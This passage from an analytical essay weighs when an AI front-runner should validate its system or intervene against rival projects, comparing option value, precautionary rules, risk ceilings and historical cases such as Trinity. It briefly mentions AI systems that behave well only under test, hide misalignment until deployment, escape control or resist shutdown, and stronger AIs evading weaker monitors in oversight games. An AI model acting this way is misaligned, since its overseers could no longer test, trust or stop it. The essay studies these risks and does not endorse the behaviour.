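Bostrom points out that the gains are small partly because the tests are infrequent and insensitive. At the rates of progress in the first scenario, the tests come after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years. If risks of 10 and 20 percent were equally likely at first and stayed constant, it would take 25 passes in a row to become 95 percent sure that the risk was 10 percent. He adds that real tests might help more than his do by guiding later safety work, as the test in the repair example does.

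In another respect the model's tests are too reliable, because the model leaves out AI systems that behave well only when they recognise a test. It also leaves out rivals. If a rival had a 5 percent chance of deploying each month, as in the running example, there would be a 64 percent chance that it had deployed before the third test, so the front-runner would probably have to decide after one or two results.

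### When waiting closes options too

Arrow and Fisher's model assumes that the valley will still be there after the planner waits. Suppose instead that a neighbour might flood it in the meantime and leave the planner with nothing. If the chance of that is above 19 percent, the planner should build the first dam at once. Building now is worth 65 for certain, while waiting is worth 80 only if the valley survives, so the expected value of waiting is below 65.

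The front-runner faces the same difficulty. If a rival deploys in the fifth month, it is too late for the front-runner to act first. Even a rival that only catches up may permanently end the chance to intervene, because it can then defend itself or retaliate, and the front-runner may never regain its lead.

The next table repeats the three-month test, with a repair to 10 percent, for some of the leads discussed earlier. The first three leads are averages. The last is a median, so its λ is ln 2 divided by the lead. The risk of acting now is 21 percent in every row.

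| Lead | λ per month | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, 20 months | 5% | 11% |
| United States over China, 7 months | 14% | 18% |
| Closed over open-weight models, 4 months | 25% | 24% |
| Top place on Epoch's index, 7 weeks (median) | 43% | 31% |

The test stops being worthwhile when λ exceeds about 19 percent a month. At 25 percent a month, what a front-runner learns by waiting still reduces its risk by 7 percentage points, but rivals add more risk than that. But if the front-runner knows that no rival can deploy within three months, testing first carries a total risk of only 6 percent.

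*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that expecting to learn more later is a reason to make the more flexible choice, if information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. In a close race, it is unclear which choice is more flexible, because a front-runner that waits keeps all its options only until a rival deploys, and may then have none.

Option value favours waiting when useful information will probably arrive before a rival catches up, and the front-runner could respond by repairing the system or abandoning the plan. Waiting can also help without new information if the action becomes safer in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that only these two benefits can make delay better than acting now, and that delay sometimes misses a key window of opportunity.

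Keeping options open can also be a reason to act. A successful intervention might leave humanity free to decide later, with better knowledge, whether to build superintelligence at all, while a rival's deployment might settle that question permanently. Irreversibility can therefore count against waiting as well as against intervening. But the argument for acting depends on what the front-runner does afterwards, because using its new power to rule everyone else would close off more choices than the intervention opened.

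Option value favours neither acting nor waiting if the front-runner can learn nothing more about its system, or would act the same way whatever it learned. Only the known benefits and dangers of waiting then matter, and the break-even formula already compares those. The base case's 8 percent includes no option value because its residual risk declines on a schedule known in advance.

Even when waiting has real option value, the front-runner can use that argument to delay indefinitely, since there is always another test to run. Bostrom describes how a decision-maker could postpone a launch forever by deciding "not today" each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about a single dominant project or an international body with wide discretion. A front-runner can guard against endless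 delay by writing down, before each test, what it will do if the system passes or fails, and skipping the test if it would do the same thing either way.

### Smaller, staged and reversible interventions

The discussion so far has assumed that the front-runner must carry out the whole intervention or none of it. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial. A limited first step might give the front-runner time to learn.

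Suppose the front-runner can take a limited action that keeps rivals from deploying for three months, perhaps by interrupting their work without destroying anything. This action carries a tenth of the full intervention's risk, or 4 percent if the system is faulty and 0.2 percent if it isn't. The front-runner uses the three months to test the system and, if necessary, repair it, which lowers the full intervention's risk to 10 percent. Then it carries out the full intervention.

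| Plan | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Full intervention now | 21% |
| Test first, then full intervention | 10.7% |
| Limited action that holds rivals back, then the same | 7.9% |
| Limited action that has no effect on rivals, then the same | 12.5% |
| Limited action that makes rivals work twice as fast, then the same | 16.5% |

The limited action is worthwhile only if it holds rivals back and is much safer than the full intervention. If it carried more than about a quarter of the full intervention's risk, the front-runner would do better to test its system and leave the rivals alone until it was ready.

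A first stage can also provide information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Where people can learn only by trying something, the chance to learn can be a reason to take a small step rather than do nothing. But the front-runner would learn almost nothing from getting through the first stage without a catastrophe. A faulty system does so 96 percent of the time and a sound one 99.8 percent of the time, so the probability of a fault falls only from 50 to 49 percent. To learn more, the front-runner would have to watch how the system behaved during the stage, for example whether it stayed within its instructions when it could have gone beyond them. Even then, a misaligned system could behave perfectly until the full intervention.

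If an action is completely reversible, this reason for delay disappears. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows that uncertainty then has no effect on when to invest, and an investor only has to compare current income with current costs. Few interventions would be close to completely reversible. A front-runner that locked a rival out of its own computers might be able to restore access, but it could not regain the rival's trust.

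It also matters which effects are reversible. Letting rivals resume work undoes what the front-runner did to them, but it doesn't restore control over a system that has escaped it. To lower q, the front-runner would need to be able to stop the system and repair the damage in time.

Suppose it could do that in half of all failures. Each such failure would still use up its only attempt and leave the world with the rival's 40 percent risk, so acting at a residual risk of q would lead to catastrophe with probability

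0.5q + 0.5q × 0.4 = 0.7q

In the running example, the front-runner could then act after 4.8 months at a residual risk of 11 percent, instead of after 6.6 months at 8 percent. The total risk would fall from 17 percent to 15 percent. But one half may be far too optimistic, because a system able to stop every rival could probably also stop its operators from switching it off.

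## Precautionary rules when both choices may end in catastrophe

Someone can accept every number in the running example and still think that 8 percent is far too high a chance of destroying the world. Option value does not support that view, because a complete expected value calculation already includes option value. A precautionary rule might support it, since such rules are meant to restrict some acts even when expected value favours them.

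Most precautionary rules come from environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. It also calls for the decision to be open, democratic and inclusive of the people affected.

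The precautionary principle is typically applied when somebody wants to do something new and profitable that everyone else could manage without. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) describes the principle, very roughly, as advice to put avoiding a catastrophe ahead of even substantial benefits. The front-runner's choice is different because the main benefit of its intervention is a lower chance of another catastrophe.

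### The least bad worst case

The *maximin* rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, but it is a poor general rule because it favors a bet that pays 7 or 6 over one that pays 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to special cases. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004), he borrows his conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Decision-makers must lack probabilities they can trust, care little about potential gains, and face unacceptable outcomes. In a 2006 article he added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Hopster lists several philosophers who set a similar plausibility threshold, so that people don't have to take precautions against every imaginable disaster. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where the buyer pays a small sum to avoid ruin.

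The front-runner arguably meets the condition about probabilities, since its values for λ and c are largely guesses. It certainly faces unacceptable outcomes, but it has no safe option. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel restates Gardiner's conditions to require a precaution that is sure to prevent the catastrophe while sacrificing little. If the danger is the front-runner's own system, the precaution is to hold back, but holding back forever leads to a catastrophe 40 percent of the time in the running example. If the danger is the rival, the precaution is to intervene, which may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

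*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) finds the same problem in climate policy. Rawls imagined one chooser with two well-defined options, one of which had a tolerable worst case. Climate policy has many decision-makers and vaguely defined options, and the measures against warming may carry catastrophic risks of their own. The front-runner is closer to Rawls's chooser, because a single organisation makes a single irreversible decision, but it has no option with a tolerable worst case either.

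Maximin then ends in a tie, since the worst outcomes of acting and of never acting are both catastrophes. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is based on how much worse each option could turn out than the best available choice. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail. It would also harm animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, while the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12.

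| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then a loss of 12, compared with 17 under treatment. Minimax regret recommends the treatment, because treating needlessly loses 5 more than doing nothing, while failing to treat could lose 7 more than treating. Philosophers disagree about which recommendation is the cautious one.

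Minimax regret also rates acting and waiting as equally bad for the front-runner. The front-runner could act with a faulty system when the rival's would have been safe, or wait with a safe system when the rival's is deadly, and either mistake loses everything.

If one catastrophe is even slightly worse than the other, maximin settles the choice in an unacceptable way. Suppose the front-runner's system has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, while the rival's has a 90 percent chance of killing all but a thousand people. Maximin forbids the intervention because it compares only the worst possible outcomes and ignores how likely they are.

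A more moderate rule gives worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports such rules and argues that aversion to risk justifies them better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. But the running example has only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, so anyone who prefers to avoid catastrophe should choose the plan that makes it least likely, however much they dislike risk. The 8 percent threshold already minimises the chance of catastrophe and gives no weight to profit, medicine or victory. Aversion to risk can change that threshold only if some catastrophes are worse than others, or some kinds of survival are better than others.

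### Rules that forbid everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that a strong version of the principle is paralysing. Every option, from regulation to inaction, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. He thinks people miss this because they consider only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value gains, worry about whatever dangers come easily to mind, and neglect a regulation's wider effects.

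The front-runner's advisers could make this mistake in either direction. A safety researcher who thinks only about q can appeal to precaution to delay the intervention, while a security official who thinks only about rivals can appeal to it to launch the intervention.

Defenders of the principle answer that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. Most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the risks of regulating and of not regulating are usually far from equal. Banning asbestos earlier would have risked far fewer deaths than asbestos caused. But this answer doesn't help the front-runner, because both dangers it faces are severe and, at the start, similar in size.

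Steel offers a more precise answer, a requirement of *proportionality*. Each version of the precautionary principle states how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be, and what to do about it, and people can adjust all three to the case. Proportionality has two parts. *Consistency* means that a version cannot justify a precaution that it also recommends against. *Efficiency* means preferring, among the precautions that pass this test, those with smaller downsides. Steel mentions pre-emptive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, as something consistency might rule out, and an intervention against rival AI projects is uncomfortably similar.

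A precautionary rule that requires people to prevent any plausible catastrophe fails the consistency test, because it requires the front-runner to stop the rival and everyone to stop the front-runner. A rule that applies only to catastrophes with a probability above 20 percent passes after two months of validation, when the front-runner's residual risk is below 20 percent and the danger from never acting is still 40 percent. A rule with a 35 percent trigger would pass today, when the residual risk is 30 percent. Used in this way, the consistency test rules out acting while the residual risk (q) exceeds the danger from never acting (c), which the break-even calculation already rules out. The test does not determine how long to validate.

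Steel's test is more useful for finding measures that reduce one danger without creating another of the same kind. Protecting the model against theft, sharing safety methods and negotiating inspections all carry some risk, but hardly anyone thinks they could kill everybody by themselves. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, similarly recommends that regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm pay for an option to prevent it later. A front-runner that spends money to slow the loss of its lead is buying such an option. If the spending halves λ, the total risk falls from 17 to 12 percent, which no ceiling on q can achieve.

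### Extreme outcomes with unknown probabilities

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. People estimate the probability of an extreme outcome from limited data, so they cannot rule out a fairly high one. If losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected loss has no limit.

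Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a loss of 10, a 1 in 50 chance of a loss of 100, and a 1 in 250 chance of a loss of 1,000. These add 1, 2 and 4 to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, each worse outcome adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The expected loss is finite only if someone sets a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, and it then depends mostly on that limit.

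If only one option has such extreme outcomes, that is a powerful reason to avoid it. If acting and waiting both have them, both expected losses are infinite, and the difference between them is undefined. Limiting how large the loss can be makes the two options comparable. In the example, the limit is the loss from one catastrophe, and the size of that loss cancels out of the comparison.

Weitzman's argument does give the front-runner a reason to use its average estimate of q instead of its most likely one. Suppose it sees a 90 percent chance that its residual risk is 4 percent and a 10 percent chance that the risk is 60 percent. The average is 9.6 percent, which is above the 8 percent threshold, so it should keep validating even though its most likely estimate is below the threshold.

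People who distrust their probabilities sometimes plan for the worst values they consider possible. This can hasten the intervention rather than delay it, because the front-runner knows less about its rivals than about its own system. Suppose it knows only that its starting risk is between 20 and 40 percent, that c is between 10 and 70 percent, and that λ is between 0.5 and 14 percent a month. If it assumes the highest value of each, its break-even risk is 29 percent and it acts after seven weeks. If the example's starting values are correct, this plan has a total risk of 23 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best plan.

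### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. Some defenders of precaution use this difference to argue that the duty not to do harm outweighs the duty to do good. Steel objects that this argument cannot justify regulations, because a government that bans a chemical is also acting, so its duty not to do harm covers any damage from the ban.

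The distinction between causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one does favour caution for the front-runner. Intervening is plainly an action, while a front-runner that holds back and lets a rival destroy the world has failed to prevent a catastrophe that somebody else caused. This argument applies even though waiting is dangerous, but how much weight it deserves is a separate question.

Let k be how many times worse it is to cause a catastrophe than to let a rival cause one. A month of validation is then worth k times rq, and its expected cost is λ(c − kq). Setting the two equal gives

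q* = (1/k) × λc / (r + λ)

so the break-even risk is the earlier one divided by k. If a self-caused catastrophe counts double, the front-runner should wait until its residual risk is 4 percent.

| Weight on a self-caused catastrophe, k | Acts at a residual risk of | Months of validation | Risk from its own system | Risk from a rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6.6 | 5.7% | 11.3% | 17.0% |
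| 2 | 4% | 10.1 | 2.4% | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 2% | 13.5 | 1.0% | 19.7% | 20.7% |
| 8 | 1% | 17.0 | 0.4% | 22.9% | 23.3% |
| 80,000 | One in a million | 63 | Almost zero | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| No limit | Never | – | 0% | 40% | 40% |

If the front-runner gives twice as much weight to risk it causes as to risk it allows from rivals, total risk rises by only about one percentage point. With this weighting, it allows about 1.4 points of risk from rivals for each point it avoids causing. Lowering its risk threshold from 4 percent to 1 percent allows about 3.6 points from rivals for each point avoided, and lowering it from 1 percent to one in a million allows 36.

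The table also shows that a front-runner that insists on a risk ceiling of one in a million under these conditions is treating a catastrophe it causes as 80,000 times as bad as one it could have prevented. Few people who think killing is worse than letting die would go that far when everyone's life is at stake.

There are reasons to treat causing harm as only slightly worse than failing to prevent it in this case. In the usual examples, the people harmed are different from the people saved, as when a doctor kills one healthy person to save five others with that person's organs, which is not permitted. But the front-runner endangers the same people it is trying to protect. It also shares some responsibility for the race if its own progress pushed rivals to hurry, as it may have. And if someone steals its model and deploys it, the front-runner can hardly claim that it merely failed to prevent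 the result.

But the weight should probably be more than 1. In the example, sixty percent of rivals' deployments would end safely, so the intervention could kill people who would otherwise have lived. It might also injure people at the rival projects or start a war, and the total leaves out any harm short of a catastrophe.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them and whether those people agreed to the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson among the critics of this practice. A surgeon who expects an operation to help still needs the patient's consent. The front-runner would risk the lives of about eight billion people, few of whom would know of the plan.

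A strict rule against imposing risks without consent would forbid nearly everything, including driving a car through a town. Steigleder and colleagues point out that a rights-based ethics of risk tends to prohibit all imposed risks. If running the system endangers outsiders, the front-runner would also have to stop validating it, while the rival would still be imposing its own 40 percent risk on people who never agreed to that either.

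The rival's conduct could count in favour of intervention. Under the *harm principle*, a government may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Some philosophers extend the principle to harms of unknown probability that are plausible and severe enough. This would justify stopping a reckless developer, but only by proportionate means. It is hard to call a method proportionate if it might kill everyone the government wants to protect.

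The argument that people would agree to a front-runner's plan if asked assumes that they accept its risk estimates. By those estimates, the plan lowers everyone's risk from 40 percent to 17 percent with the best timing, so everyone seems to gain. But someone who thinks a rival's deployment would carry only a 10 percent risk would want the front-runner to wait until its own risk was 2 percent. Reasonable people will disagree by more than that about matters this uncertain, and the front-runner would be risking other people's lives on its own beliefs.

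Who benefits also matters. The philosopher Simon Caney objects to gambling with the climate partly because almost all the benefits go to those taking the risk and not to those bearing it. A front-runner that gained wealth or lasting power from its intervention would face the same objection. Giving up those gains in advance, for example by handing control of the system to an international body, would answer the objection about fairness, but it would not mean that the people put at risk had consented.

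In practice, the objection is a demand for authorisation by an institution that represents the people at risk. This goes further than the Wingspread Statement, which calls for an open and democratic process that includes them. Authorisation need not take extra time, since a public process can run alongside validation. If it does delay the front-runner by three months beyond the best date, the total risk rises by one percentage point, to 18 percent. The greater danger is that publicity alarms rivals into working faster. If they worked twice as fast from the first day, the total risk would be 22 percent. That is a substantial increase in risk to accept for legitimacy, but a front-runner that cites it as a reason for secrecy has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

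### Limits as protection against biased judgement

The arguments so far depend on the front-runner estimating the inputs honestly and well. A company or government that would gain from acting has an incentive to underestimate q and overestimate λ. It also chooses which experts to believe. A limit set earlier, when less was at stake, might work better than a new calculation by people who want to go ahead.

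Steel's argument for precaution based on past mistakes, as the Internet Encyclopedia summarises it, supports this. He argues that when people repeatedly make the same kind of serious error, they should correct for it. Regulators have often responded too late to real hazards, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved little or no regulation. He says the delays arise when an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or distant, and a front-runner considering an intervention is such a party.

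Hansson calls a related error the "tuxedo fallacy", which is treating real uncertainty as if it were a casino game with known odds. A formula that turns four guesses into a launch date of 6.6 months makes this mistake easy to make.

Suppose the front-runner believes its starting risk is 15 percent and λ is 10 percent a month, when the true values are 30 percent and 5 percent a month. It calculates a break-even risk of 13 percent and acts after less than three weeks, when the true residual risk is almost 27 percent. The next table compares this result with those of fixed ceilings, assuming the same biased team judges when it has met each ceiling.

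| Rule | Total risk with accurate estimates | Total risk with biased estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the break-even risk | 17% | 27% |
| Ceiling of 8% | 17% | 19% |
| Ceiling of 4% | 18% | 17% |
| Ceiling of 1% | 23% | 21% |
| Ceiling of one in a million | 38% | 38% |

Even the 1 percent ceiling beats the biased calculation by about 6 points. A fixed ceiling helps partly because it ignores λ, so a front-runner cannot launch early by exaggerating its rivals' progress. The front-runner can still deceive itself about q, but a stricter ceiling allows for that error. The ideal ceiling here is 4 percent because the team thinks its system is twice as safe as it is.

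A strict ceiling loses its advantage when the errors are smaller. If the front-runner underestimates its starting risk by a fifth and overestimates λ by a quarter, following the calculation results in a total risk of 18 percent, compared with 22 percent under the 1 percent ceiling. The case for a strict ceiling therefore depends on how biased the decision-makers are likely to be, which they are badly placed to judge.

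The bias can also favour delay. People will blame the officials who approve an intervention if it goes wrong, but they will blame the rival if its system causes the disaster. Officials who fear blame may therefore keep asking for more tests long after waiting has become the greater danger, and a ceiling on q gives them an excuse to do so.

### The price of a fixed ceiling

The people who set a risk ceiling can get it wrong too. A committee that chooses one years in advance has to either guess how fast rivals will move or ignore the question. It may also copy a number from an industry where stopping work is safe. The next table shows the total risk under different ceilings for three values of the rival hazard. The highest value corresponds to an average lead of seven months.

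| Ceiling on the residual risk | λ of 0.5% a month | λ of 5% a month | λ of 14% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | 17% | 28% |
| 4% | 6% | 18% | 31% |
| 1% | 4% | 23% | 37% |
| One in a million | 11% | 38% | 40% |
| Best possible | 4% | 17% | 25% |

At a hazard of 0.5 percent a month, the break-even risk is 0.98 percent, so a 1 percent ceiling is almost exactly right. At 14 percent a month, the same ceiling wastes most of the intervention's potential benefit. A ceiling of one in a million is bad in every column. Even with the slowest rival, the last 46 months of validation needed to meet it remove less than one percentage point of residual risk, while the danger from rivals keeps growing.

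Minimax regret produced a tie between acting and never acting, but it is useful for choosing between ceilings. If the front-runner has no idea which column applies, a ceiling of about 7 percent keeps the total risk within 4 percentage points of the lowest possible in all three columns. With a 1 percent ceiling, the total risk could be 12 points above the lowest possible.

A front-runner could also adopt several ceilings in advance, such as 1 percent while no rival is close and 8 percent once one is. It would then again be tempted to exaggerate the rival's progress, so somebody who gains nothing from the intervention should decide which ceiling applies. That person should also check q, because a ceiling offers little protection if the people it restrains also measure q.

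Maximin and outright bans on risky acts work only if waiting is safe. Otherwise they either give no answer or protect the front-runner's moral record while making everyone less likely to survive. The distinction between causing and allowing harm still matters when a rival is close, as does the lack of consent. But neither can justify lowering the risk threshold more than moderately unless the front-runner ignores the people a rival might kill. The strongest remaining argument is the one from biased judgement, which would support a limit below 8 percent even for someone who cares only about the total risk.

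How far below depends mainly on λ. A 1 percent ceiling adds less than one percentage point to the total risk if the rival hazard stays under about 1.5 percent a month, which means an average wait of at least five and a half years. None of the measured leads comes close to that, but an agreement with reliable inspections might. Anyone who wants the front-runner to meet a very strict limit therefore has good reason to try to slow its rivals first.

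## Ceilings used in earlier decisions and in today's AI rules

People have set limits on catastrophic risk before, mostly when they could safely wait. The closest parallel to the front-runner's position is the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. The United States had started building the bomb because it feared Germany would get one first.

### The Trinity test

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the laboratory at Los Alamos, worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they react with each other. If a region of hot air produced more energy than it lost, it would heat the air around it, and the reaction could spread across the world. Oppenheimer discussed this with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow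 Up the World*, the two men thought the danger of a German bomb meant they had to continue while they tried to estimate the risk.

Hans Bethe and other physicists compared the most energy that nitrogen reactions could supply in very hot air with the energy the air would lose. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report. Where they did not know a value, they assumed a dangerous one, for example that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they meet. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature to which no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air.

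A year after the test, the three physicists still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

These calculations could not make the bomb any safer, because they could not change whether ignition was possible. The only remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake. Los Alamos scientists made a serious one in 1954, when they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted.

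The limit usually attributed to Compton comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. By her account, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. When a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

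Two other accounts give figures about a tenth of the one in Buck's article. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* puts Compton's figure at one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg mentions odds of 3 in 10 million in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. The number is weak evidence that the project ever had a numerical limit, because it was published 14 years later, it varies tenfold between accounts, and a leading participant rejected it.

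If Compton did use Buck's figure, he gave surprisingly little weight to the danger of waiting. Buck quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Suppose he thought giving up the bomb would have given Germany a one-in-ten chance of winning the war. A limit of three in a million would then imply that he considered a German victory only about one thirty-thousandth as bad as the end of life on earth. Someone who cares mainly about distant generations could defend that judgment if they expected people to overthrow the Nazis eventually.

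### The German bomb that did not exist

The danger of waiting also turned out to be much smaller than the project's leaders had feared. In June 1942 Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no access to intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew what American ones knew. The Germans decided at about that time that a bomb would take too much effort to build during the war.

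By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme would not succeed. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not treat the question as settled while any doubt remained. In November 1944, Allied investigators captured documents in Strasbourg that their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him pointing out that this was eight months before the Trinity test.

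Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, but the project did not slow down. The United States was still at war with Japan, and President Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once it was clear there was no race with Germany.

In the running example's terms, the rival hazard λ had fallen to almost zero, and so had the break-even risk. With no rival close to a bomb, the physicists could have spent a few more months checking their argument without making it more likely that someone else would cause a catastrophe. If the delay had prolonged the war, more soldiers and civilians would have died, but that was not the original reason for hurrying. A front-runner that begins validation because of a particular rival should decide in advance what evidence would show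 that the rival is no longer a threat, and who will judge that evidence, because a project leader can always find some remaining doubt.

A few years after overestimating Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union's. It considered 1953 the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, almost four years earlier. The German case therefore doesn't justify assuming that rivals are always further behind than they seem.

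### Particle colliders

Around 2000, some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce a form of matter that would convert the earth into more of itself. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the moon for billions of years without destroying it. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz derived an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the probability of catastrophe.

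In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent objected that this bound was not reassuring enough, because with six billion people alive it still allowed for an expected 120 deaths. He argued that to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10^15 per year, even if future generations were ignored. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the real risk was far below their bound, so Kent was mainly objecting to treating the bound as enough by itself.

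Kent could ask for such a strict limit because nobody needed the collider to prevent another disaster. If Brookhaven had waited five years, physicists would have learned some things later, and another country's collider was no more likely to destroy the world in the meantime than Brookhaven's was. The product λc, which raises the break-even risk, was practically zero.

Collider physicists also knew that similar collisions had happened many times in nature without a catastrophe. A front-runner in AI will not have such evidence, because nobody has ever used a powerful AI system to stop every rival.

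### Tolerable risk in British industry

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has published numerical limits for industrial risk. It regards a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in nearly all circumstances. It regards risks below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

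The regulator has suggested that a single site should have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills fifty or more people. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be less likely than 1 in 800 billion per year. The regulator never meant its figure for such cases, but the extrapolation shows that an 8 percent risk is far above anything industrial regulators permit.

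An industrial regulator can be this strict because closing a dangerous plant ends the danger. The front-runner's break-even rule is closer to the rule for the middle range, since both compare what another step of safety work achieves with what it costs. Applying the British rule to the running example would mean waiting until a month's exposure to rivals is several times as harmful as a month of validation is helpful. If G is that multiple, the front-runner acts at

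q = λc / (Gr + λ)

With G at 2, the front-runner acts at a residual risk of 4.4 percent, and the total risk is 18 percent. With G at 10, it acts at 1 percent, and the total risk is 23 percent. The best plan has a total risk of 17 percent. The British rule favours safety because safety measures cost the company money, while an accident could kill workers and neighbours. That reason for favouring more validation doesn't apply to the front-runner, because people could die whether it acts or waits. Someone who thinks causing a catastrophe is worse than allowing one may still want G to be above 1.

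### Proposals for numerical limits on AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to limit AI risk. A *capability threshold* is an ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a system has it, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Risk thresholds are more principled because people care about the harm itself, but they are much harder to apply because nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.

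Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. They expect risk thresholds to become more useful if risk estimates improve.

In interviews, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared AI with nuclear power and suggested that a tolerable risk of human extinction might be around 1 in 100 million a year. With the example's values for r and c, this would be the right limit for a front-runner's intervention only if rivals were expected to take more than 16 million years to deploy. The figure makes far more sense as a limit that governments enforce on every developer, because then rivals could not deploy unsafe systems either.

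| Decision | Proposed or reported level of risk | Main reason not to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity test, in Buck's account | 3 in a million, once | Germany in 1942, the war with Japan in 1945 |
| Brookhaven collider, upper bound | 2 in 100 million | Earlier scientific results |
| British industry, member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year for each person | Lost production |
| Russell's suggestion for AI | About 1 in 100 million a year | Earlier benefits of AI |
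| Front-runner in the running example | 8 in 100, once | A rival with a 40 percent risk |

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI, much as Compton's colleagues had calculated the risk from the bomb. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treats supervision as a game between a weaker AI system that checks a stronger one and the stronger one, which tries to get past it. When the stronger system was far more capable, the best arrangement they found succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in three other games.

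These percentages depend on simple games, so they aren't suitable estimates of q. The energy balance calculation for the atmosphere relied on well-tested physics and could rule out a catastrophe, whereas the oversight calculation assumes that trends in small games will continue in real AI development.

Regulation has not gone as far as Russell's proposal. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk and explain which ones they will accept. A company may define those levels by what its models can do, and the code does not set a maximum probability of harm for all companies.

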